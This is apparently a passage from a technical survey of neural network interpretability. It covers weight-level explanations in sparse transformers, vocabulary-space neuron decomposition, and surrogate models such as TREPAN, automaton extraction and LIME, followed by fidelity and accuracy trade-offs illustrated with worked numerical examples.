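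To score a rule, they keep the weight only where the rule applies, and measure how much of the increase in loss from removing it everywhere this prevents. They also try the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.00004, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If keeping it only elsewhere cuts the increase to 0.00036, those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which here is 0.9. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest measure also requires a reliably high average score on ten fresh samples of text.

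| Model | Same text | Fresh text | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from MLP layers. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect pass. The comparison between Drori's two models is more useful because both were trained on the same stories, whereas the sparse model from Gao and colleagues was trained on code and Pythia-70m on general text. The low figures for dense models are the most direct evidence that superposition and related problems make individual weights unreadable.

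Published summaries give different figures for the explained share in sparse models. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31%, which doesn't match any column of its results table. A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35%, which corresponds to the single test on fresh text. The choice of language model for writing the rules can shift the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stays the same.

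Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most parameters of a sparse model have an explanation. This is true but not very informative. If 99% of a model's million weights are zero, explaining 15% of the rest covers 1,500 weights and leaves 8,500 unexplained.

The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. They mostly check one token and its neighbours, so a weight that matters "inside a quotation" or "when the text refers to a person" would probably fail the test even if it had a clear role. Removing one weight at a time can also miss weights that compensate for each other's removal. Still, the test sometimes reveals detail that isn't visible in a neuron's activations. One neuron in the code model appears to detect digits, but its nine input weights matter in different cases, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

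### Translating neuron weights into words

Only one of the four approaches works on existing dense models with billions of parameters. It multiplies a neuron's output weights, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores. Rotating the residual stream and the unembedding matrix together changes the vector's coordinates but not these scores, so the vocabulary provides fixed reference points for reading the weights.

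A neuron with several roles produces a confusing mixture of tokens. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, separate the mixture with ROTATE, a method that relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. If nine of ten tokens score 0 and one scores 10, the kurtosis is 8.1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of about 3, and scores split evenly between 1 and −1 have a kurtosis of 1. In two older language models, neurons that other researchers had linked to a single concept had unusually high kurtosis, with the median at the 90th or 95th percentile of random neurons.

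ROTATE starts with a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a vector v of the same length that minimizes

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cosine similarity of v and w

The first term favours a vector that acts on a small set of tokens, the second keeps it close to the original weights, and λ sets the balance. The resulting vector is called a vocabulary channel. The method then masks the tokens that contributed most, so the next search has to find a different channel, and repeats this 50 times for each weight vector. No step requires running the model on text.

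Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they matched each neuron's weights with features from sparse autoencoders trained on the models' activations. The faithfulness test measures whether text that fits a channel's description activates the neuron more than other text does. In the completeness test, a language model is given an input that strongly activates the neuron and has to pick the right channel description out of five.

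| Test and method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, best autoencoder result | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, best autoencoder result | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
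| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE outperforms the other methods in every comparison, but in Gemma more than half of its channels fail the faithfulness test, even though the test is not especially demanding. Removing channels gives stronger evidence. When one channel was removed from a neuron's output weights and the model decoded the resulting vector into words, that channel's tokens appeared 87 to 90% less often. Removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

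Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons. For moderately strong activations, a language model judge chose these descriptions over those from a leading activation-based method in 63 to 69% of comparisons. On the inputs that activated a neuron most, ROTATE nearly tied with another method, which combines activating examples with token scores. This pattern makes sense because methods based on the strongest activations are built from many of those inputs and few of the moderate ones.

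The search needs no data, but a language model wrote the descriptions using each channel's top tokens and its strongest examples in 2 million tokens of text. The method also depends on the residual stream having roughly the same meaning in a middle layer as at the output. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers where this holds reasonably well, and found the largest gains in middle and late layers. Channels made of tokens would be a poor fit for a neuron that tracks something with no typical vocabulary, such as nesting depth.

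### The distance to frontier models

Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, is a conservative basis for comparison. Llama-3.1-8B is about 22 times smaller, and ROTATE has been applied to only a few hundred of its neurons. The model that Braun and colleagues decomposed is about 2,600 times smaller than GPT-3, and they say the largest networks have trillions of parameters. Goodfire intends to scale up VPD but expects it will probably need further changes first.

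Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse training ever to produce a frontier model, or to make one fully interpretable. They would like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same circuit patterns in larger dense models. They also suggest connecting a sparse model to a frontier model by bridges and training it on a narrow part of the frontier model's behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Both plans assume that the behaviour has a reasonably simple description. They acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no such description.

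## How surrogate models are built from inputs and outputs

Developers of commercial models often keep the weights private but let customers submit inputs and see the outputs. That is enough to build a surrogate. The procedure is much the same whether the surrogate is a decision tree, an automaton or a linear formula:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Submit each input to the network and record the output.
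3. Choose a class of readable models, such as decision trees of depth three.
4. Find the model in that class whose outputs come closest to the recorded ones.
5. Measure the agreement on fresh inputs that played no part in the fitting.

In the notation of *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, b is the network, w is a candidate from the readable class I, and S measures the error between two outputs. Fitting then means finding the w in I that minimizes

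S(w(x₁), b(x₁)) + S(w(x₂), b(x₂)) + … + S(w(xₙ), b(xₙ))

The true answers don't appear in this sum, so a good surrogate also reproduces the network's mistakes.

The type of output affects how much each query reveals. A class label shows only which side of a boundary an input lies on, while a probability also shows how strongly the network favours that class. Researchers often convert a probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because log-odds can be any number, like the output of a linear formula, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become log-odds of 0, 2.2 and 4.6.

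The type of model chosen as the surrogate limits what the explanation can express. A surrogate that adds up a separate effect for each input can't show that two inputs matter only in combination. A decision tree can show this, but a tree large enough to show every combination is hard to read, so most methods cap or penalize the surrogate's size.

Even within a class, the program may not find the best model. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that the usual way of growing trees is a heuristic. Exact solvers can find the best tree or rule list of a given size and prove that no better one exists, but they scale poorly to large problems. A greedy algorithm missed the tree that fits the |x1 − x2| network's outputs of 0, 1, 1, 0, but an exact search over trees of depth two would have found it.

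### Where the inputs come from

The choice of inputs has the most influence, because fitting compares the surrogate with the network only on those inputs. Suppose a lender's network outputs twice an applicant's income, and every applicant in the lender's records has a debt of exactly half their income. The formulas 2 × income, 4 × debt and income + 2 × debt all match the network on every record. A single query with an income of 4 and no debt separates them, because the network gives 8 and the formulas give 8, 0 and 4.

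Varying each input independently helps separate the inputs' effects, but it also creates combinations that rarely or never occur, such as a retired 20-year-old. Training does little to make the network's outputs sensible for these combinations, and a small surrogate that has to fit them has less capacity to fit ordinary cases.

The same choice affects the final check, because researchers usually draw the fresh inputs from the same source as the first set. High agreement therefore shows only that the surrogate works for that source. In the lender's example, the surrogate 4 × debt would pass a test on new applicants as long as their debts were also half their incomes.

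### Growing a tree with queries

Early rule extraction methods mostly searched through possible rules and checked them against the network. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* instead treats extraction as a learning problem in which the network can label as many new examples as the learner needs. Their later algorithm, TREPAN, uses this approach to build decision trees.

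An ordinary tree learner divides a fixed set of examples into smaller and smaller groups. If it starts with 1,000 examples, a node four levels down has about 60 on average, so the lowest splits are based on few examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating more examples for any node that needs them. It draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path from the root to the node, such as "income above 40". The network, which Craven and Shavlik call the oracle, then labels the new example. In their experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before each split.

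TREPAN also chooses the order in which the tree grows. Many tree learners finish one branch before starting the next, whereas TREPAN always expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Reach multiplied by (1 − fidelity) estimates how much the node contributes to the total disagreement. Because the tree splits the nodes with the highest values first, its splits are likely to be where they help most if it has to stop growing early.

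For example, a credit network might take two inputs, income and debt in thousands, and approve an application if income minus twice the debt is above 20. To build a surrogate, a researcher who doesn't know this rule starts with six applicants from the training data and later adds two generated ones.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Source | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0 | training data | reject |
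| B | 25 | 5 | training data | reject |
| C | 30 | 10 | training data | reject |
| D | 50 | 5 | training data | approve |
| E | 60 | 10 | training data | approve |
| F | 70 | 30 | training data | reject |
| G | 55 | 11 | generated, income above 40 | approve |
| H | 45 | 15 | generated, income above 40 | reject |

TREPAN scores possible splits by their gain ratio, which is high when a split sorts the examples into unmixed groups. For the first six applicants, the best split on income is at 40, halfway between C and D, and scores 0.46. No split on debt scores above 0.17, so TREPAN puts the income split at the root.

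Each branch now contains half of the applicants. On the low-income branch, all three applicants are rejected, so its priority is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. The high-income branch has two approvals and one rejection. If the tree approves everyone there, the branch's fidelity is 2/3 and its priority is 0.5 × (1 − 2/3) ≈ 0.17. TREPAN therefore expands the high-income branch.

Without new queries, a learner would see approvals at debts of 5 and 10 and a rejection at 30, and would probably put the threshold in the middle, at 20. The generated applicants G and H narrow the gap to between 11 and 15, so the threshold moves to 13:

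```
income above 40?
    no:   reject
    yes:  debt below 13?
              yes:  approve
              no:   reject
```

This tree agrees with the network on all eight queries but disagrees on some new ones. It rejects an income of 90 with a debt of 20 and an income of 35 with no debt, both of which the network approves. The network weighs debt against income, so its boundary is a sloping line. The tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only approximate the slope with steps.

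TREPAN's stopping rule would catch some of these mistakes. Three identical outputs are weak evidence that a branch contains only one class, so TREPAN keeps querying. With the settings used in the experiments, it stops when there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases at the node belong to the same class. By an exact calculation, 59 identical outputs would be enough, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. If enough of the low-income queries gave the same output as the one with an income of 35 and no debt, TREPAN would split that branch too.

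The example leaves out TREPAN's m-of-n tests, which are splits that pass when at least m of n conditions hold. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. The test "2 of {income above 40, debt below 13}" would fit the whole example tree into one node. A test such as "at least 3 of these 5 conditions" shortens a tree even more, because it replaces ten separate combinations. It is less clear whether such a test is as easy to read as an ordinary one.

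Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes and tested them on four problems, two of which involved DNA sequences. The trees agreed with their networks on 86 to 96% of test cases. The networks had at most one small hidden layer, but the algorithm does not require this. In his thesis, Craven (1996) notes that it applies to a trained network "or any other learned model".

One weakness of TREPAN is that it draws each feature of a query separately, so apart from the path conditions, it ignores how features occur together. If high earners in the training data nearly always have large mortgages, TREPAN will still generate many examples of high earners without large mortgages, and these examples will influence which splits it chooses.

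### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

Decision trees suit inputs with a fixed list of features, but some networks read sequences of any length. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state vector, a list of numbers, after each symbol. The last state vector determines whether the network accepts or rejects the sequence.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use a deterministic finite automaton as the surrogate. An automaton has a finite number of states. Each symbol in a sequence moves it from one state to the next, and it accepts the sequence if the final state is an accepting one. To find an automaton that matches the network, they use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* needs two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the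 network accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all sequences. If it doesn't, the query returns a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the two disagree.

One of their test languages contains every sequence of 0s and 1s in which both symbols appear an even number of times. Suppose a network has learned it perfectly. L* starts with membership queries on the shortest sequences. The network accepts the empty sequence and 00, and rejects 0, 1 and 01. Two states, one accepting and one rejecting, are enough to explain these answers. Either symbol leads from the accepting state to the rejecting one. From the rejecting state, a 0 leads back and a 1 changes nothing.

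This automaton rejects 11, but the network accepts it. The counterexample shows that 0 and 1 can't lead to the same state, because adding a 1 gives a rejected sequence in the first case (01) and an accepted one in the second (11). L* gives them separate states and proposes an automaton with three. That one still treats 01 like 0, so it accepts 010, which the network rejects. Separating those two as well gives four states:

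| Sequence so far | As it is | With 1 added | With 0 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | reject |
| 0 | reject | reject | accept |
| 1 | reject | accept | reject |
| 01 | reject | reject | reject |

Each row represents a state, and the rows differ because the network treats the continuations differently. The four states record whether the number of 0s and the number of 1s so far are each odd or even. No further counterexample exists, so the extraction ends.

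The equivalence query is difficult in practice because nobody can test infinitely many sequences. Random sampling finds disagreements slowly when the automaton and the network differ on only a few sequences. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rough automaton from the network's state vectors by dividing the space of possible vectors into regions and treating each region as one state. They then search for a sequence on which the two automata disagree and run the network on it. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions and continue.

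This step makes the method a mixture of direct and indirect interpretability, because L* learns only from the network's outputs but the search for counterexamples needs access to its internals. The benefit of that access is clearest on balanced parentheses, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so each proposed automaton was correct only to a certain depth, and the counterexamples increased that depth. In 400 seconds, the search with state vectors reached a depth of eight for both networks tested. Random sampling reached two for one network and three for the other, because random strings almost never contain deep, correctly nested brackets.

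The counterexamples can also reveal faults in the network. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, but extraction soon showed that it also accepted "25.net". Another network accepted a string with unbalanced parentheses, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly.

Weiss and colleagues took under two seconds to extract the correct automaton for each of seven simple, standard two-symbol languages that networks had learned. But L* doesn't tolerate noise, and any irregularity in the network adds states to the automaton. For the email network, it built an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. They also acknowledge that the automaton and the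 network may still differ even when the search finds no more disagreements.

### Fitting rules one filter at a time

Another intermediate method uses the network's structure to divide one difficult fitting problem into many easier ones. In *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021) work with image networks whose hidden units can output only two values. They also convert the images to black and white pixels, so every layer receives and produces yes-or-no values, which logical rules can describe.

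One way to build a surrogate model of a convolutional network is to collect the patches each filter processes, along with its output for each patch, and fit a rule to these pairs. A rule for a 3-by-3 filter might be "the middle-right pixel is white and the bottom-middle pixel is black, or the bottom-right pixel is white". The rule applies at every position in the image, as the filter does, so its length depends on the filter's size, not the image's.

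The fitting program starts with a random rule made of up to 40 alternatives, each a list of conditions joined by "and". It repeatedly picks a patch that the rule misclassifies. If the rule wrongly rejects the patch, the program removes conditions from one alternative. If the rule wrongly accepts it, the program adds a condition. In the end, it keeps the version with the fewest errors on separate validation data.

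Max-pooling layers need no fitting because they are already an "or", outputting "yes" if any unit in a small area does. The rules for each later layer take the previous rules' outputs as inputs and are fitted using the network's own intermediate values as labels.

Burkhardt and colleagues compared fitting rules layer by layer with fitting the same kind of rule directly to the images and the network's final outputs. The layer-by-layer rules agreed with the network more often on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, and the advantage was largest for the photographs.

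Burkhardt and colleagues call their method decompositional, but each rule is a small surrogate fitted to the inputs and outputs of a single filter, without using the filter's weights. For a 3-by-3 filter with one input channel, the approximation is unnecessary, because nine black or white pixels have only 512 combinations and a complete table could describe the filter exactly. With more channels or larger filters, the table quickly becomes too big. Burkhardt and colleagues concede that the formulas are too large for people to inspect on real data, and think they are most promising for automatic verification.

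*Latent Debate* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. A conventional surrogate S only has to match the outputs of the model M, so that S(x) ≈ M(x). A structured surrogate also has to approximate the model's internal computation, which requires some access to the internals.

### LIME and the neighbourhood of one input

The surrogates so far are all global. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, instead fit a new local surrogate for each prediction. Their method is called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For an input x, it looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

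L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, L measures how badly g imitates it near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The error is a weighted sum over samples z:

L = sum of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The proximity weight πₓ(z) is close to 1 for samples near x and close to 0 for distant ones. Ribeiro and colleagues use πₓ(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between x and z and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The symbol z′ stands for a readable version of z, which may differ from what the network receives.

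For a one-dimensional example, let f(z) = |z|, which is the earlier two-unit network with z = x1 − x2. We want to explain its output at z = 1, using five samples and σ = 1.

| Sample z | Network's output | Distance from 1 | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.02 |

Because the samples lie symmetrically around 1, the slope of the best line is the sum of weight × (z − 1) × output, divided by the sum of weight × (z − 1)². This gives 0.81 / 0.88 = 0.92, close to the true slope of 1. The error comes from the sample at −1, on the other side of the bend.

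The slope depends on σ. It is 1.00 to two decimal places with σ = 0.5, 0.67 with σ = 2, and 0.60 with equal weights for all five samples. A narrow neighbourhood gives the right slope here, but it relies almost entirely on three samples. For a less regular network, it might pick up a small, unimportant fluctuation.

The penalty Ω determines whether the explanation includes a feature. With σ = 1, the best line has a weighted error of 0.07 and the best constant 0.81. If Ω adds 0.5 for a nonzero slope, the line still has the lower total, 0.57 against 0.81. If Ω adds 1, the line's total is 1.07, so LIME would return the constant and leave the feature out. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues use a simpler penalty, which adds nothing for up to K features and forbids more. Finding the exact best K features takes too long, so they first select K with the Lasso, a form of linear regression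 that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

LIME represents a text in readable form as a list of the words it contains. It creates new samples by deleting random words, then records how the classifier's output changes. For images, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out. The surrogate then gives each word or patch a coefficient, regardless of how the network processes it internally.

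An example from the LIME paper shows why a surrogate model can be useful. A classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME's explanation gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, and because the held-out data had the same quirk, the problem didn't show up in the accuracy score.

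Ribeiro and colleagues mention two limits of LIME. First, the chosen features may be unable to express the reason for a prediction. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph as "retro", greying out patches can't reveal that the tone is responsible. Second, the network's output may be so nonlinear near x that no linear formula fits, but LIME can estimate the error on the samples and report it. Random sampling adds another source of uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

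### Surrogates for language models

A language model's input is text, so researchers first have to decide what to count as a feature. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, use variables that the text describes. For an experiment on heart disease, they chose 20 risk factors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and gave each one a probability distribution. They drew 20,000 simulated patients from these distributions, described each patient in sentences, and prompted three language models ten times each for the patient's ten-year risk. For each model, they then fitted an ordinary linear regression to the 200,000 pairs of patient and predicted risk, which gave one coefficient per risk factor.

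The coefficients allow direct comparisons between models. The one for waist-hip ratio, an established risk factor, was 9.3 times as large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as for GPT-4. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it was slightly negative and not statistically significant. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't describe current ones.

A second experiment was about kidney function. Doctors estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. An older formula also raised the estimate for Black patients, an adjustment that medical societies have since abandoned. Han and colleagues fitted the same type of formula, with a multiplier for race, to the language models' estimates. A multiplier of 1 would mean that race made no difference.

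| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Abandoned 2009 formula | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

This is a good use of a surrogate because the question is about behaviour. A hospital that wants to know whether a model gives different estimates for otherwise identical patients doesn't need to know which weights are responsible. But the experiment could only find this effect because the researchers included race as a variable, and they warn that finding no bias in such a test doesn't rule out other biases.

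Han and colleagues prefer simulated patients to real ones partly for privacy and partly because a model may have seen real records in training and repeat what it memorized. Their heart disease surrogate predicted actual heart attacks and strokes slightly better than two standard risk scores in the health records of 357,113 people. They take this as support for the surrogate's explanations, but a surrogate can predict outcomes well without closely matching the language model. In the kidney experiment, the language models' estimates tended to cluster around certain values, and the surrogates smoothed the clusters out. They count this smoothing as an advantage, and it may be one for a doctor who wants a stable estimate, but it is an error in explaining the language model because the clustering is part of the model's behaviour.

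Another approach, used by LIME, treats the pieces of a single text as features. This is difficult because words often affect the output in combination. Suppose a sentiment model gives the following four scores when we mask "not", "bad", both or neither in a review, and we fit a linear surrogate to them.

| Words left in | Model's score | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
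| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The best linear surrogate gives "not" a coefficient of 0.3 and "bad" a coefficient of 0, although "bad" has a large effect on the score. It lowers the score when it appears alone and raises it after "not", so the two effects cancel. All four predictions become correct with one interaction term, which adds 0.2 when both words are present or both are missing, and subtracts 0.2 when only one is present.

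With 256 words, there are 32,640 possible pairs and far more groups of three or more, so a program can't test them all. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) finds the important ones in two stages. It first masks random subsets of the words, records the outputs, and fits gradient boosted trees, a sum of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. This surrogate is too complicated to read, so the method then converts it exactly into a sum of interaction terms like the one above and keeps only the strongest. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the surrogate's agreement with the model.

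Features can be words, sentences or image patches, depending on the task. Butler and colleagues masked whole sentences in a question-answering task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and masked both image patches and words for a model that matches pictures with captions. The recorded output also varies with the model. For a film-review classifier, they used the positive class's score before it was converted to a probability. For models that write text, they measured how unlikely the original answer became when parts of the prompt were masked.

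Trees add one condition at a time, so the method works best when smaller groups of the words in a strong interaction also have strong effects. Butler and colleagues checked this on two tasks by dropping one word from each of the strongest interactions, and over 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest. However, the models in those tasks were much smaller than Llama. The hardest case would be a pure either-or rule, such as one with outputs 0, 1, 1, 0, because the inputs have no separate effects that could lead the trees to their interaction.

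Even with 200 terms for one prediction, a person would probably read only the top few, and those alone may match the model much less closely than the full list.

Language models can also build surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 clinical prediction models and wrote a formula for each one's log-odds. It worked only from the outputs and never tried to look inside the models. Its formulas matched the models slightly more closely than a human analyst's, but typically had about three times as many terms, including about two dozen products of two variables.

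## Fidelity, accuracy, size and cost of surrogates

Adding terms to a surrogate usually makes it match the network's behaviour more closely but also makes it harder to read. To decide whether the extra terms are worth having, researchers need to measure fidelity separately from accuracy.

### Fidelity and accuracy on the same ten cases

For a classifier f and a surrogate g, fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the two give the same label:

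fidelity = (number of inputs where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs)

Accuracy is the same fraction with the true label instead of f(x). Suppose a lender's network predicts whether ten borrowers will repay their loans.

| Borrower | True outcome | Network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | repay | repay | repay |
| 2 | repaid | repay | repay | repay |
| 3 | repaid | repay | repay | repay |
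| 4 | repaid | default | repay | default |
| 5 | repaid | default | repay | default |
| 6 | defaulted | repay | default | repay |
| 7 | defaulted | default | default | default |
| 8 | defaulted | default | default | default |
| 9 | defaulted | default | repay | default |
| 10 | defaulted | default | repay | repay |
| Accuracy | | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Fidelity | | | 50% | 90% |

Surrogate A predicts outcomes more accurately than the network, but it agrees with the network on only half of the borrowers. Borrower 4 couldn't use A to find out why the network predicted a default, because A predicts repayment. Surrogate B makes all three of the network's mistakes and one more, so it is the least accurate of the three models. It is still a much better surrogate than A, because it disagrees with the network on only one borrower.

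The accuracies of the network and the surrogate limit fidelity but don't determine it. If the network's accuracy is a and the surrogate's is b, fidelity is between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. For surrogate A, that means anywhere from 50% to 90%. If both models are right 99% of the time, fidelity is at least 98%, but this may only mean that both have learned the same easy cases. Checking whether the surrogate reproduces the network's mistakes is then more informative.

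For a network that outputs numbers, the usual measure of fidelity is R-squared against the network's outputs:

R² = 1 − (sum of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (sum of (f(x) − m)²)

where m is the network's average output. Suppose the network outputs 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the surrogate 12, 18, 32 and 38. The first sum is 16 and the second is 500, so R² is 0.97. If the true answers are 0, 30, 20 and 50, the same formula with the true answers in place of f gives an accuracy of 0.56 for the surrogate and 0.69 for the network.

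R² also depends on how much the network's outputs vary. Errors of 2 on outputs of 24, 25, 25 and 26 give an R² of −7, much worse than predicting the average every time. Some researchers prefer the root mean squared error, which is 2 in both examples, but it is in the units of the output, so it can't be compared between tasks.

### How an average hides a rare group

Suppose a surrogate agrees with a network on 99% of 9,800 salaried applicants and on 30% of 200 self-employed ones. Its overall fidelity is 97.6%. If the surrogate disagreed with the network about every self-employed applicant, its overall fidelity would still be 97.0%.

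Limits on size make this kind of failure more likely. TREPAN, for example, first splits the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of applicants who get to that node. The self-employed group, with 2% of applicants and 30% fidelity, scores 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014. A node with half of all applicants and 95% fidelity scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so TREPAN splits it first, even though its fidelity is already much higher. The tree may then reach its size limit before it splits the self-employed group.

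Other methods prevent the surrogate from separating out small groups. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) required each leaf of most of their trees to hold at least 10% of the training cases, so a group of 2% could never have its own leaf. Before fitting, they also merged categories covering less than 20% of cases into "other". These choices keep the trees small and comparable, but it remains unclear how well the surrogates handle small groups.

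One remedy is to report fidelity for each group separately. Another is to average the groups with equal weight, which gives 64.5% for the lender. Both require someone to identify the groups first, and the test set must contain enough members of each.

### A soft decision tree for handwritten digits

*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017), an early and much-cited attempt to turn a modern image network into a tree, shows how the three quantities interact. The tree classifies handwritten digits. Each inner node multiplies all 784 pixels by a filter, adds a bias, and converts the result into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for each of the ten digits, and the prediction comes from the leaf most likely to be reached.

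"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" reports that a tree of depth eight reached 94.45% accuracy on test images of handwritten digits when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when trained on a convolutional network's output probabilities. The network itself reached 99.21%. The probabilities help because they contain more information than the label. When the network assigns a small probability of 1 to an image of a 7, the tree can learn something about both digits from that image.

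These accuracies put the tree's fidelity between 96.0% and 97.6%, by the limits given earlier. The tree is not a small surrogate, since its 255 filters and 256 leaves contain about 203,000 numbers. But each image passes through only eight filters, and a reader can view each filter as a picture. So the tree may be readable one prediction at a time, even though few people would study all of it.

### Twelve ways to approximate a random forest

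Mairhöfer and colleagues compared surrogates more systematically, but their black box was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 500 decision trees. Nine of their 12 methods use only the forest's predictions and would work the same way on a network. The other three also use the forest's trees. They compared the methods on 11 simulated problems and 67 benchmark data sets, 28 of which had numerical outcomes.

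The table shows five of the methods on numerical outcomes. Sizes come from the simulations.

| Method | What it builds | Match with the forest's predictions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | a tree with a linear formula in each leaf | closest on 23 of 28 benchmark sets | generally under 10 splits, plus the formulas |
| Linear model | one linear formula | among the best three on 14 of 28 | up to 77 coefficients |
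| Node Harvest | a weighted average of overlapping rules | among the best three on 7 of the 13 sets it could handle | up to 103 components |
| ART | a new tree that resembles the forest's trees | generally weak in the simulations | 3 or 4 splits |
| MRT | one tree taken from the forest | generally weak in the simulations | up to 671 splits |

The more faithful surrogates were mostly the more accurate ones. SLIM also had the best average rank at predicting the true outcomes, ahead of a decision tree fitted directly to those outcomes. This is expected when the forest itself is accurate.

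Size is harder to judge because SLIM's split count leaves out the formulas in its leaves. A tree with ten leaves and 20 variables could contain 210 coefficients in addition to its nine splits. A larger surrogate is also not always more faithful. In the simulation where MRT had 671 splits, it matched the forest's predictions worse than any other method, because a single tree poorly approximates the average of all the trees in the forest.

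On classification data, inTrees, a short ordered list of rules, had the best average rank for both fidelity and accuracy, followed on fidelity by two kinds of small tree. In the simulations, all three used between five and nine conditions. When the task was to recognise digits from noisy seven-segment displays, the tree fitted to the true labels matched the forest better than any surrogate did, contrary to the usual advice to fit surrogates to the black box's outputs. However, the training set had only 200 cases, and the researchers did not query the forest on extra inputs. Being able to do so is the main advantage a surrogate has over an ordinary model.

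They mostly used recommended or default settings, and note that tuning could change the rankings. They report fidelity in the benchmarks mainly as ranks, which identify the closest surrogate but don't show whether it is close enough.

### How large a tree has to be

Better algorithms can't completely remove the conflict between size and fidelity, because a small network can compute some functions that no small tree can. Vidal and Ferry mention either-or patterns and rules that count how many conditions hold. For both, the number of leaves a tree needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

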